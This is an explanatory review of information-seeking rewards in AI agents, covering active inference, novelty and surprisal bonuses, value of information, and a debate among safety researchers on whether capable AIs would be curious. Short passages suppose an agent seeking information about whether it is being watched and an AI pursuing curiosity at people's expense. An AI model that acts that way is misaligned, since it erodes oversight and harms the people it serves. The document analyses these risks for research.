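Large agents can't calculate epistemic value exactly, and a poor approximation can reverse its effect. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues (2023) tested an agent built from neural networks on a simple sorting task. Each image showed a square, an ellipse or a heart, which the agent could move up, down, left or right. It had to take squares to the bottom-left corner and the other shapes to the bottom-right. The agent scored more for reaching the bottom edge closer to the correct corner, and lost one point if it didn't reach the edge within 50 moves.

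One version of the agent maximised reward alone and solved the task. A second version minimised expected free energy and almost always chose "down". Shapes were as likely to start on the left as on the right, so moving straight down earned zero on average, which was better than running out of time.

The cause was a common definition of expected free energy in work with neural networks:

$$G(a) \approx D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(x'\mid x,a)\,\|\,Q(x')\big) - \psi r$$

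Here $P(x'\mid x,a)$ is the agent's prediction of the next state, $Q(x')$ is its belief after seeing the next image, $r$ is the reward, and $\psi$ sets the reward's weight. The agent minimises $G$, so it does best when the new image leaves its prediction unchanged. It kept the divergence small by repeating one action until it could predict that action's results well.

The error comes from replacing the separate posteriors for each possible observation with a single belief, which reverses the divergence and changes its sign. In the T-maze, entering an arm at the start would then score −0.737 bits instead of 0.531, and staying at the junction would score 0. The perfectly reliable cue would score negative infinity, because it would rule out a state the rat had given a probability of one half.

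In the 2024 version of their paper, Champion and colleagues report a score of 0.99 for the reward-only agent and −0.02 for the agent minimising expected free energy. Giving the second agent a deeper network for estimating future values improved its score only to 0.09. Raising $\psi$ from 1 to 1,000 then lifted the score to 0.94, because the reward outweighed the faulty term. In another test, the researchers trained agents on reward alone for 200,000 steps, then added the faulty term at a small fraction of its full strength. Even at 1%, the term sharply reduced the reward the agents collected.

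The 2023 version also tried three other forms of the term, and none solved the task. One rewarded a fall in entropy, as information gain should, but numerical errors crashed its training.

Replacing the neural networks with exact tables of probabilities did not remove the problem. Champion and colleagues found that the usual formula can mislead an agent when its prediction and its belief after an observation are based on different priors. Suppose the prediction gives two states equal probability, the prior behind the belief gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the observation is uninformative. The formula then gives an expected information gain of −0.737 bits, which is impossible because this quantity can't be negative.

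These experiments used one task and one family of networks, and Champion and colleagues expect other definitions to behave better. They also note that an earlier active inference agent by Fountas and colleagues solved the same task. The failure is therefore evidence against a particular approximation, not against rewarding information gain.

### Repairs and larger systems

*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (Champion, Bowman and colleagues, 2024) repairs the formula by separating a *forecast distribution*, which describes what the agent expects to happen, from a *target distribution*, which describes what it wants. The information gain uses only beliefs from the forecast, so it can no longer be negative.

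The repair does not explain where the formula comes from. The same paper gives one definition of expected free energy that yields all four standard formulations, but nobody has justified that definition, and it allows only some preferences over observations. A second definition has a justification but yields only two of the four formulations, and neither is the split into pragmatic value and information gain.

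The number of possible plans is also an obstacle, as it is for other agents that plan to gain information. *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference* (2025) describes scoring every plan as intractable for real robots. Its agent uses an additional, more abstract model to predict slow changes further ahead. Other agents search only part of the tree of plans or reuse calculations from one step to the next. According to *Distributional Active Inference* (2026), most practical agents still depend on a learned model of the world, often with explicit planning.

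*AXIOM* (2025), one of the more capable systems, learns simple video games from pixels. It divides each image into objects, learns how they move and collide, and adds new parts to its model when the existing ones can't explain what it sees. It outperformed popular reinforcement learning methods on ten games that its developers designed, when each method had only 10,000 steps of experience. The developers had not tested it on the complicated control tasks common in reinforcement learning. Much of its success also comes from built-in assumptions about objects, so the comparison is weak evidence about the value of seeking information. *Active Inference for Self-Organizing Multi-LLM Systems* (2024) applies the split between information gain and pragmatic value to a system of several language models.

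Kaul and colleagues built *JAXbounce* because researchers had mostly tested active inference in very small worlds. Earlier agents for games like Pong played on grids of five by six or eight by four cells. In *JAXbounce*, 15 continuous numbers describe the ball and bat, and the agent compares up to 400 plans of up to 100 steps each. The benchmark study ran more than 10,000 simulations, but most used only the pragmatic part of expected free energy. The study included epistemic value only in experiments where the agent did not know how the world behaved. How much epistemic value contributes in large environments is still largely untested.

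### An agent's beliefs about itself

Active inference agents have some beliefs about themselves. De Vries and colleagues describe a variant called *sophisticated inference*, in which an agent considers both what will happen if it acts and what it will then believe. A rat planning this way can predict that it will know where the food is after visiting the cue. Kaul and colleagues give their agents beliefs about the position of their own bat and about how noisy their sensors are. An agent that wrongly assumes its sensors are clean can put too much trust in bad readings. These beliefs concern the agent's body, its senses and its future knowledge of the task, not its training or oversight.

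Epistemic value covers every hidden state in the model, so it would also cover a fact about oversight if the model included one. Suppose the rat believed there was a 50% chance that an experimenter was filming, and could find out by looking through a window. At the start, looking would be worth 1 bit, the same as visiting the cue. Once the rat knew where the food was, the correct arm would be worth 1.6 bits, so the rat would choose the food over the window.

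## How information gain differs from novelty and prediction error

Designers who want a curious agent often reward something easier to compute than information gain. They may use a *novelty bonus*, which rewards rarity, or a *prediction-error bonus*, which rewards bad predictions. In a maze where every action has a fixed result, all three rewards can send an agent to much the same places, since it usually can't predict what it will find in a place it has never visited and has something to learn there. The rewards lead the agent to different places when part of the environment is random.

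### Two simpler bonuses

In its simplest form, a novelty bonus needs only a counter. On the $n$-th visit to a state, the agent receives

$$r^{\text{novelty}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

so the first visit pays 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. A plain counter is of little use to an agent with a camera, because two images are almost never identical. As Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, explain, Bellemare and colleagues dealt with this in 2016 by inferring a *pseudo-count*. They looked at how much a predictor's probability for an observation changes after the predictor sees it once more. A big jump means that the observation was still unfamiliar.

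A common prediction-error bonus is the surprisal of the observation,

$$r^{\text{error}} = -\log_2 q(x\mid h,a)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the agent's model gave to observation $x$ after history $h$ and action $a$. An observation with a probability of one half pays 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/256 pays 8 bits. On average, by the agent's own reckoning, the bonus equals the entropy of its forecast, which is the expected information gain plus the entropy that would remain if the agent knew $\theta$. This second term, the noise term, is *irreducible*, because no amount of data removes it, while the uncertainty about $\theta$ is *reducible*. (*Beyond Noisy-TVs* uses the terms aleatoric and epistemic.) A prediction-error bonus pays for both terms and information gain pays only for the first.

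### A random screen and a familiar coin

Suppose a room contains a screen that shows one of 256 images at each step, chosen at random with equal probability, and the agent already knows this. The surprisal reward is 8 bits for every viewing, no matter how many came before. The novelty bonus falls slowly. After 25,600 viewings, the agent has seen each image about 100 times, so the bonus for the next one is about 0.1. With a still picture, the bonus would have dropped to that level after 100 viewings. The expected information gain is zero throughout, since the agent has nothing left to learn about how the screen works.

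The coin that favours either heads or tails is in the same room, and the agent's one toss so far came up heads. The agent has been in this room 10,000 times and has seen plenty of coins land both ways, so a second toss offers almost no novelty, but it is still expected to give 0.211 bits of information about the bias. The agent has never entered the room next door but can predict its contents exactly, so going in would be novel but would give no information about them.

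| Option | Novelty bonus | Expected surprisal (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the random screen again | about 0.1 | 8 | 0 |
| Toss the coin a second time | 0.01 | 0.680 | 0.211 |
| Enter the predictable new room | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for surprisal watches the screen, which gives it nearly twelve times as much reward as the coin. An agent rewarded for novelty goes next door, and one rewarded for information gain tosses the coin. *Novelty is not surprise*, a study of how people explore, also describes novelty-seeking as favouring actions that lead to rarely visited states, even when there is no doubt about where those actions lead.

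Agents' attraction to random screens has been called the *noisy-TV problem* since Burda and colleagues described it in 2018. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* distinguishes a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a button. A novelty bonus is vulnerable only if it counts images, because an agent whose bonus counts rooms soon loses interest, whatever is on the screen.

### When noise is informative

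The zero in the table applies only if the agent already knows how often each image appears. Suppose instead that it starts by treating every possible set of 256 probabilities as equally likely. The first viewing then has an expected information gain of 0.61 bits. For roughly the first 500 viewings, the agent expects to learn more from the screen than from the second coin toss. After that, it expects to learn more from the coin, and after 25,600 viewings, the expected gain from another is only 0.007 bits. An agent that seeks information may therefore watch a noisy screen for a long time even when it is working as intended.

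The agent may also never stop watching the images. Suppose its model assumes that a hidden list fixes the image at every step, with no randomness. Anyone who knew the whole list could predict every image, so the noise term is zero and all 8 bits of surprisal count as information. The list is endless and each image reveals one more entry, so the agent keeps earning reward. For this agent, information gain and prediction error are the same reward.

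The designer's choice of unknown can have the same effect. In the table, $\theta$ is the rule by which the screen works. If $\theta$ also includes the current image, every look resolves 8 bits of uncertainty about $\theta$, and an agent that understands the screen perfectly will keep looking.

### An alarm and a display

Viteri and colleagues test a range of intrinsic rewards with a trap of this kind. Their agent faces a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and then its display goes dark. In play mode, the display responds to button presses with random digits and colours, generated by a rule the agent already knows, but it never shows whether the alarm will ring. The agent hears the alarm in either mode.

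Inspection is the better way to explore. An agent that inspected knows the rule, so it could generate a convincing record of the display, and it would hear the same alarm. An agent that played can't reconstruct the answer it skipped, because silence so far could mean that the alarm will sound later or never. Viteri and colleagues use this asymmetry as their general criterion. One policy explores better than another if its history could substitute for the other's but not vice versa.

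A novelty bonus for rarely seen outputs favours play whenever the agent is scored over at least 64 steps, and a surprisal bonus favours play at any discount rate. *Empowerment* rewards an agent for being able to influence what happens next, measured as the mutual information between its actions and a later observation. It also favours play, because the buttons control the digit on the display and inspection would turn the display off.

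Information gain does better here, though not perfectly. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that the alarm will never ring, and it has 2 bits of uncertainty in total about whether and when the alarm will ring. Inspection yields 1 bit at once, so an agent that prefers early gains to late ones will inspect. But an agent that has unlimited time and values early and late gains equally has no reason to inspect. It expects the full 2 bits in either mode, because a long enough silence makes it almost certain that no alarm is coming. Viteri and colleagues prove that an agent rewarded for its total information gain always favours better exploration when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each some probability. These results describe the policies that maximise each reward exactly, and a trained agent may not find them.

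### Three knowledge-seekers in a maze

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, tested the difference on *knowledge-seeking agents*, theoretical Bayesian agents whose only goal is to learn about their environment. They built small working approximations and put them in a 10-by-10-tile maze. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward 75% of the time when the agent stood on it. The agent could sense only which of the four neighbouring tiles were walls, so the dispenser looked like any empty tile until it gave a reward. To choose a move, the agent simulated 600 possible futures, each up to six steps long.

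The three agents used different measures of knowledge as their reward. The first received the fall in the entropy of its beliefs, which is information gain. The second, called Shannon, received the surprisal of each observation. The third, called Square, received minus the probability of the observation, so it also earned more from improbable observations. Aslanides and colleagues call the last two *entropy-seeking*. In a world without randomness, these two agents would behave like knowledge-seekers, because an observation could be improbable only if the agent was unsure which world it was in.

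To show what happens otherwise, the researchers added a tile that produced random observations, drawn from a set so large that each one was less probable than anything else in the maze. In *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind the paper, Aslanides (2016) placed this tile next to the starting position. Both entropy-seekers stayed there and stopped exploring. The information-seeker ignored the tile, because its observations would not change the agent's beliefs about the maze, and explored as usual. The test was designed to trap the entropy-seekers, so it shows that they have this weakness but not how often an ordinary environment would expose it.

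The ordinary maze had some randomness too, in the dispenser, and there the result depended heavily on the agent's *model class*, the set of worlds it considered possible. Under the narrow model, the agent knew the layout of the maze and knew that there was exactly one dispenser, and was unsure only where it was. Under the broad model, it had to learn the layout as well, and treated each tile as a separate question. The thesis gives the share of reachable tiles that each agent had visited after 200 steps, averaged over 50 runs, with the standard deviation:

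| Reward | Narrow model | Broad model |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 77.2% ± 20.6 | 98.8% ± 0.9 |
| Square | 66.2% ± 27.4 | 86.9% ± 7.8 |
| Shannon | 65.9% ± 29.6 | 72.7% ± 10.0 |

Under the narrow model, an agent that finds the dispenser has nothing left to learn. The entropy-seekers then stay on the dispenser, because its irregular payouts are the only remaining source of surprise. The information-seeker expects no information from any action, so it moves at random and reaches new tiles by chance. Its lead in the first column is therefore partly due to moving at random while the entropy-seekers stand still. The spread is large because an agent that happens to find the dispenser early has no further reason to explore.

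Under the broad model, finding a dispenser gives no information about the other tiles, so the information-seeker keeps exploring. In the run that Aslanides and colleagues illustrate, it found the dispenser early but ignored it, because its utility gave no weight to reward and it used rewards only as evidence. By step 440 it had discovered more than 90% of the maze. It was still gaining information from tiles it had already visited, because each visit without a reward slightly raised the probability it assigned to the tile being empty.

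Two details make the broad-model figures harder to interpret. Aslanides found that calculating the entropy of the whole maze took too much computation, and replaced it with a measure based on how likely each tile was to hold a dispenser. The agent learned the layout, but its reward depended on its beliefs about dispensers. Shannon's poor result may also be partly due to the planner, which needs an upper limit on reward. Surprisal has no upper limit, so the programmer had to guess one. If the guess is too low, the agent pursues ever less probable events, and if it is too high, the agent plans badly in general. Square avoids this problem because its reward is bounded, which may be why it did so much better.

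Both entropy-seekers also collected more reward under the narrow model than an otherwise identical agent whose goal was reward. The dispenser was the only source of noise and the only source of reward in the maze, so agents that stayed for the noise also collected reward. Aslanides could not explain why the reward-seeker did worse, and considered a flaw in the planner or a programming error but found neither plausible. This anomaly is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but the contrast at the noisy tile does not depend on them.

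Aslanides also considered a model in which the agent knew the maze and was unsure only of its own starting position. The agent could work out its position from a few observations of the surrounding walls, and would then have no incentive to explore further. The same agent in the same maze could therefore look for a dispenser, map every tile or just find out where it was, depending on which facts its model left uncertain.

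### Ice, lava and moving walls

Agents that learn with neural networks have more trouble separating noise from knowledge. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) compared novelty, information gain and empowerment in a grid world with ordinary floor, patches of ice where the agent slipped at random, and lava that ended the episode. The first agent was *tabular*, meaning that it kept a table of how often each action had led from one position to another. It ran for 10,000 steps, five times with each reward.

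The information-seeker discovered the most, but it often died. It kept returning to the ice to learn how it would slip, and sometimes slipped into the lava. Part of this was real learning, since estimating the probability of each result takes many slips. The empowerment-seeker stayed where it started because it could predict what its actions would do there, and it never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of information gain and empowerment explored most of the grid and avoided the ice once it had recognised it as uncontrollable, so it made more discoveries per death.

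The second agent was DreamerV3, which takes only pixels as input and learns its own compressed description of the world. Mantiuk and colleagues trained it in four kinds of environment, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random, and then tested whether it could reach a goal in new ones. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did well in the predictable environments, and agents trained on empowerment did better in the random ones. In the harmless random environment, where walls moved unpredictably, the agent trained on information gain fixated on the walls, stayed near its starting corner and seldom reached a goal.

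Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that in practice information gain often fails to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty, contrary to what theory would suggest. A likely explanation is the formula they used for Dreamer, which rewards the KL divergence between the agent's beliefs about its next state before and after it sees the next image. This measures what the agent learns about its current situation, not about how the world works. The agent earns a reward each time it looks at a moving wall because it learns where the wall is now, even if it already fully understands that the wall moves at random. By the same measure, the random screen would yield a reward of 8 bits per viewing.

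The novelty reward failed differently. Dreamer's description of the world kept changing during training, so the counter registered familiar scenes as new. The agent earned its bonus while moving among a small set of states, and its observations were the least varied of all. The grids were small, and the first experiment had only five runs per reward, but both failures follow from how the program measured the reward, so a label such as "novelty" or "information gain" isn't enough to predict what an agent will pursue.

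### What people follow

*Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these rewards people follow, using a human version of the noisy screen. Participants saw one image at a time, with three discs below it, and clicked a disc to move to another image. Each image represented one of 61 states in a network. Six states formed a path to a goal, and two were traps that sent people back towards the start. One disc in the fourth state on the path led to a region of 50 states. In each of those states, two discs led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led out of the region.

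Participants had to find a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the network was arranged so that each participant would find the same one every time. Some kept finding the 2-franc goal and had reason to hope for a better one, while those who kept finding the 4-franc goal knew that it was the best.

To see what each reward predicts, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents of each type in the same network, with no money at stake. The information-seekers found the goal fastest the first time, in a median of 57 actions, compared with 236 for agents that clicked at random. All three types were drawn to the random region at first. Over the next four rounds, the information-seekers spent less and less time there, while the novelty-seekers and surprisal-seekers spent more. By the fifth round, more than half of the surprisal-seekers failed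 to leave within 3,000 actions.

The human participants behaved more like the novelty-seekers. Of the 57 people Modirshanechi and colleagues analysed, those in the 2-franc group searched for as long in the fifth round as in the second, and spent much of that time in the random region. Some members of the 4-franc group also kept exploring it. Poor memory doesn't seem to explain this, because 30 of the 57 reconstructed the entire path to the goal when asked afterwards to draw the connections. The researchers also fitted a learning model with each reward to some of the participants and tested it on the rest. The model with novelty as its reward described most people best, and the one with information gain came second.

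The 2-franc group's search was partly sensible, since better goals existed. But the search did not tail off, which counts against information gain. Still, the evidence has limits. The participants came from around one Swiss campus and averaged 24 years of age. The novelty model had 27 adjustable parameters and predicted a little over 40% of choices in the first round, where guessing would get 33%, and over 60% in the last. Modirshanechi and colleagues present the model as a summary of the data and don't claim that it is how people think. They also point out that the random region was more like switching channels, where each click brings a new picture, than staring at static. They compare it to endless scrolling on social media.

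The task also affects what people explore. *Novelty is not surprise* had earlier found that novelty best described exploration in a maze without a random region, and suggested that people asked to draw an accurate map might reasonably seek uncertainty instead. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, participants had minimal instructions and no reward. The study compared novelty with *learning progress*, the rate at which a person's predictions are improving, and found that both contributed to what people chose to explore. Like information gain, learning progress runs out when there is nothing more to learn from a stimulus. People may therefore spread their search over new places when they are looking for a prize, but attend more to whether they are learning when there is no prize.

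### Places and hypotheses

A novelty-seeker that always moves to the least-visited state ends up visiting all states about equally often. An information-seeker goes wherever the next observation would best separate the hypotheses it still considers possible, which may mean returning to a familiar room to try the one switch it hasn't touched. Simulations in *Merits of Curiosity*, by Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues, support this contrast. They used 135 varieties of 100-state networks, with different numbers of corridors, branches, traps and random rooms. Of the six rewards tested, information gain was the best for discovering states and for building an accurate model of the network, and novelty was the best for spreading visits evenly.

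The network's layout could reverse the ranking. In networks with many one-way links to a trap, novelty-seekers discovered new states faster, because information-seekers tried every action and so kept falling into the trap. In heavily branched networks, novelty-seekers fell behind because they tended to follow a known action to a rare state and leave other branches untried. Novelty-seeking does well in mazes like the one used in the early human experiments, so Gruaz and colleagues suggest repeating those experiments in more branched mazes.

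They also found that surprisal and information gain can look almost identical in a record of early behaviour. Along the path of an agent that moved at random, the two rewards had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was still learning. But agents that pursued the two rewards eventually behaved differently. The surprisal-seekers spent much of their time in the random room, while the information-seekers drifted towards random movement once they had little left to learn.

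The difference matters when a reward appears late. Gruaz and colleagues let agents explore for 2,000 steps and then placed a reward at a random state. When the agents were told where it was, those that had pursued information gain reached it fastest because their model was more accurate. When the agents weren't told, those that had pursued novelty found it first because they were still visiting every state. A household robot with a novelty bonus would keep opening every cupboard about equally often. A robot rewarded for information gain would skip the cupboards whose contents it could predict, but would return to a familiar drawer if another look might show which of two people had been moving the keys.

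## Wanting information for its own sake and for another goal

Suppose a closed box holds either a red or a blue ball, with equal probability, and an agent earns 10 points for naming the colour. The points go into an account that the agent can't see, so naming a colour teaches it nothing. It can expect 5 points if it guesses and 10 if it looks first. The coin that favours either heads or tails lies beside the box, and no points depend on it. Looking in the box gives 1 bit of information, and tossing the coin gives 0.531 bits. An agent whose only goal is points looks in the box and ignores the coin, while an agent that wants information for its own sake wants to do both.

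The agent that ignores the coin seeks information *instrumentally*, as a means to something else. For the agent that wants to do both, information is a *terminal* goal, something it wants for its own sake.

### Bits and points

The *value of information* is how much better an agent can expect to do at its goal if it learns something before choosing. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, takes the idea from a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard, who asked how much reward a decision-maker would give up for a clairvoyant's answer. Most observations are less reliable than a clairvoyant, so the general definition averages over what the agent might see:

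$$\mathrm{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a R(b_o,a) \;-\; \max_a R(b,a)$$

Here $b$ is the agent's present belief, $b_o$ is its belief after observation $o$, and $R(b,a)$ is the reward it expects from action $a$ under a given belief. The value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore what it learns. It is measured in points, or whatever else the agent is trying to get, rather than in bits.

The table adds a detector that reports the ball's colour correctly 90% of the time.

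| Observation | Information gain (bits) | Value of information (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Look in the box at even odds | 1 | 5 |
| Look in the box when already 90% sure of red | 0.469 | 1 |
| Read the detector at even odds | 0.531 | 4 |
| Read the detector again after it reported red | 0.211 | 0 |
| Toss the coin | 0.531 | 0 |

The second reading of the detector is worthless even though it concerns the ball. It can only make the agent surer of red or return it to even odds, and neither result gives the agent a reason to change its answer. The value of a look also depends on the size of the prize. A prize of 100 points would make the look at even odds worth 50 points, but the look would still give 1 bit.

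### Planning to learn without a bonus

An agent that plans optimally under uncertainty gathers useful information without any extra reward for doing so. It treats its own belief as part of the situation and considers how each action might change that belief:

$$V(b) = \max_a\Big[R(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o\mid b,a)\,V(b_o)\Big]$$

$V(b)$ is the total reward the agent can expect from belief $b$ onwards, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards and can be set to 1 for a short game like this. Naming a colour without looking is worth 5 points. Looking earns nothing immediately but leads to a belief worth 10, whichever colour the agent sees, so the agent looks. It would accept a penalty of up to 5 points for looking.

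This works because of the shape of $V$. An agent that gives red a probability of $p$ can expect $10 \times \max(p, 1-p)$ points, so the graph of $V$ is V-shaped, with its lowest point at even odds. An observation moves the belief up or down, and because the graph never curves downwards, the average of the two new values is at least as high as the old one. Wei notes that the same holds for long tasks.

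The agent has to look more than one reading ahead. After the detector has reported red once, one more reading is worth nothing, but two more are worth 0.72 points together, because two reports of blue would change the agent's answer. An agent that valued readings one at a time would stop after the first.

A greedy agent, which always takes the action that looks best now, does worse. Suppose one slot machine always pays 6 points, and another is equally likely to pay 10 every time or nothing every time. The greedy agent plays the safe machine forever, because it expects only 5 points per play from the other. A planner with two plays left tries the uncertain machine first and expects 13 points in total instead of 12. If the uncertain machine is the good one, the greedy agent earns 4 points less on every play than it could. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function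 Approximation?* (2026) identifies a class of problems in which acting greedily is enough, because one record of outside events, such as customer demand, shows how every policy would have done. Where the rewards or the effects of actions are unknown, a greedy agent's losses grow in proportion to time.

Neural networks can learn to explore from reward alone. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, fine-tuned a small language model to choose among three slot machines whose odds stayed fixed for a random number of rounds. The model had access to a record of its recent choices and rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, it scored 0.704 when the odds lasted 30 rounds on average. Thompson sampling, a standard exploration method, scored 0.614. The model's score fell to 0.043 when the odds changed after every round,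 and to −0.052 when its memory was very short.

Rentschler and Roberts conclude that exploration disappears without repetition and memory, but they measured reward rather than exploration itself. When the odds change every round, no strategy can beat chance, so an agent that kept exploring would score the same as one that had stopped.

*Emergence of Exploration in Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning via Retrying* (2026) produces exploration with another purely reward-based objective, which assumes that the agent may get to try again. On Craftax, a large open-ended game, this method did about as well as a tuned standard method that gives agents a bonus for varying their actions.

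### Epistemic value as a substitute for planning

Active inference can lead to similar behaviour for a different reason. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) explains that the standard expected free energy scores fixed sequences of actions and does not represent how later actions could depend on what the agent sees. This is called *open-loop* planning. In the box example, an open-loop planner expects 5 points from both "name red" and "look, then name red", because it does not consider saying "blue" if the ball is blue, so it has no reason to look. If the designer adds one point per bit of information, looking first scores 6. The planner then looks, updates its belief, plans again and names the right colour.

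Wei's theorem compares two open-loop planners, one of which adds epistemic value to the reward, with the optimal planner. All three update their beliefs as observations arrive. Let $L$ be the amount by which an agent's expected total reward falls short of the optimal planner's. Wei proves that

$$L_{\text{open}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I$$

$$L_{\text{epistemic}} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \frac{(C+1)\,\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,I - \frac{C+1}{1-\gamma}\,I$$

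Here $I$ is the optimal planner's average information gain per step, and $R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward. $C$ bounds how much more often the other planners reach a given situation than the optimal planner does, and $\epsilon$ measures how poorly the optimal planner's actions score under the open-loop planner's own evaluation.

Epistemic value therefore lowers the upper bound on the shortfall, but this doesn't show that the shortfall itself is smaller. The bound may also fall only slightly. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R_{\max} = 10$, the terms containing $I$ shrink by one part in 90. Wei describes the bounds as conservative, so the real benefit could be larger.

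The theorem also has demanding conditions. On average, a new observation must raise the reward the agent expects by at least as much as it reduces the information left to gain. The planner with epistemic value must rate the optimal planner's actions at least as highly as the other open-loop planner does. And every action must be expected to yield at least 2 nats of information (about 2.9 bits). An unknown with two possible values yields at most 1 bit, so the theorem covers neither the box nor the rat's T-maze. Wei adopted the last condition partly to make the algebra work, and notes that in many tasks the value of information soon falls to zero, after which the planners differ little.

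When gathering information loses points, a planner that uses epistemic value can choose differently from an optimal planner. Suppose looking in the box loses 3 points and tossing the coin loses 0.3. The optimal planner looks in the box, because what it learns is useful, and doesn't toss the coin, because the result is useless. For the open-loop planner with one point per bit, looking first scores 5 − 3 + 1 = 3, so it doesn't look. Tossing first scores 5 − 0.3 + 0.531 = 5.231, so it tosses the coin. No exchange rate between bits and points corrects both mistakes, since the planner needs more than 3 points per bit to look and less than about 0.56 to refuse the toss.

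Sophisticated inference, the variant in which an agent considers what it will believe later, corrects the open-loop planning but keeps the information bonus. The agent counts useful information twice, once for the points it leads to and once for the bits, and would give up as many as 6 points for a look worth 5. Wei warns that such an agent may be "distracted" from its task. A designer can reduce the distraction by sharpening the agent's preferences, which brings it closer to seeking information only as a means to another goal.

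The information bonus can also be too small for an agent that doesn't plan ahead. In *Curiosity is Knowledge*, Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) studied agents that choose one query at a time by weighing its information gain against its expected cost. They proved that such an agent's beliefs converge on the truth if, at every step, the weighted information from at least one query is at least as large as that query's cost. The agent must also start with limited uncertainty and be able to tell the hypotheses apart by their costs. The same condition on the weight helps to bound the agent's total losses. In a simulated search for the best point on a curve, larger weights than necessary led to extra exploration and greater losses. In tests on chemical plumes, the weight had to be larger when the sensor readings revealed less about the unknown.

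### Must a capable mind be curious?

People sometimes argue that any very intelligent AI would be curious, because a mind that isn't curious can't learn. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies in *A mind needn’t be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*. The argument runs as follows:

1. To achieve difficult goals, an AI has to learn a lot about the world. It probably needs to notice what surprises or confuses it, and to keep working on that until it understands.
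2. Humans do this because evolution gave them a drive to do it, and many humans also value discovery for its own sake.
3. A mind could do the same things without the drive, by working out that it needs to know something in order to reach its goal.
4. Therefore, the fact that an AI has to investigate does not imply that it will value investigation.

Soares compares curiosity with the survival instinct. A robot fetching coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, because it can work out that it won't deliver the coffee if a truck hits it. This argument doesn't settle whether AIs will have something like human drives.

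The optimal planner supports the third premise, since it looks in the box and places no value on bits. But optimal planning usually takes far too much computation, and a more limited agent often can't calculate what a fact will be worth. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Soares address this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone who notices an odd patch of dirt, digs for no particular reason and finds treasure. A mind without curiosity, they argue, could learn from past cases that odd things are sometimes worth a look, adopt a policy of investigating them when doing so takes little effort, and refine the policy as results came in.

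Yudkowsky and Soares go further than the original argument and consider instrumental calculation the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, because it wastes no effort on things like useless puzzle games. They suggest that an AI with a drive for curiosity might replace it with a calculation. This is hard to reconcile with their argument that an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become an AI that wants happiness, because it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery as a goal would refuse to give that goal up. The replacement is more plausible for an AI that has a habit of investigating but doesn't value the habit. They also allow that language models may come to value some useful strategies for their own sake, as humans did.

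Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, expects developers to write the reward function by hand and include curiosity in it, because agents in complex environments won't train well without it. Developers have already used curiosity rewards for Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very sparse rewards. A commenter on Soares's post argues that a superintelligence could use planning to decide what is useful to investigate, without a reward for curiosity, but that such a reward would help an AI become that capable.

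Byrnes thinks a curiosity drive makes alignment harder, because an AI might satisfy its curiosity at people's expense. A robot in a burning house should not be torn between saving the person inside and finding out how people behave in a fire. Byrnes accepts that an intelligent enough AI could probably manage without the drive, just as a person can read a dull book because it will help with a project.

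The two positions are compatible because Soares is talking about what a finished mind needs, and Byrnes about what developers will need while they train one. If Byrnes is right about training, it is still unknown whether an agent would keep wanting information for its own sake after the reward for gaining it stops.

Rentschler and Roberts's results don't refute Byrnes, because they trained their model on recordings of random play. Random play easily finds the rewards with three slot machines, but it would almost never find the prize in a maze with twenty forks. Language models trained only on outcomes can also fail to gather information they need, which gives developers a reason to add a bonus for gaining information. However, a second commenter on Soares's post notes that a fleet of robots can pool its experience, so no single robot has to investigate much. Each could act on a different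 hypothesis, and the others could learn from the result.

### Telling the two motives apart

An agent that looks in the box may want the points, the information or both. To separate these motives, an experimenter can announce that naming the colour no longer earns points, and deduct half a point for each look. The look still gives 1 bit. An agent that seeks information only instrumentally will stop looking, and one that keeps looking despite the penalty has a drive for information itself. The experimenter can also measure the strength of the drive by raising the penalty until the agent stops.

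Langosco and colleagues ran a similar test with surplus keys, which their agents went on collecting.

But an agent may keep inquiring for other reasons. It may not have understood the announcement, or may suspect that the colour will matter again. Scientific American's *How the Science of Curiosity Boosts Learning* describes human curiosity as especially important for learning when there is no immediate payoff, but a fact with no immediate payoff can still be useful later. An agent may also try things at random. Rentschler and Roberts's model kept exploring the slot machines even when its training gave no weight to rewards from later rounds. They suggest that its choices varied because it was unsure which machine was best. If so, its behaviour would look like curiosity without being a preference for information.

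Stopping also does not prove that an agent has no drive. The drive may be too weak to outweigh the loss of half a point, or it may cover only some kinds of information. For example, a drive to learn where things are would not extend to the colour of a ball. An experimenter therefore needs to test several kinds of information and vary how many points the agent must give up to get each one, down to almost none.

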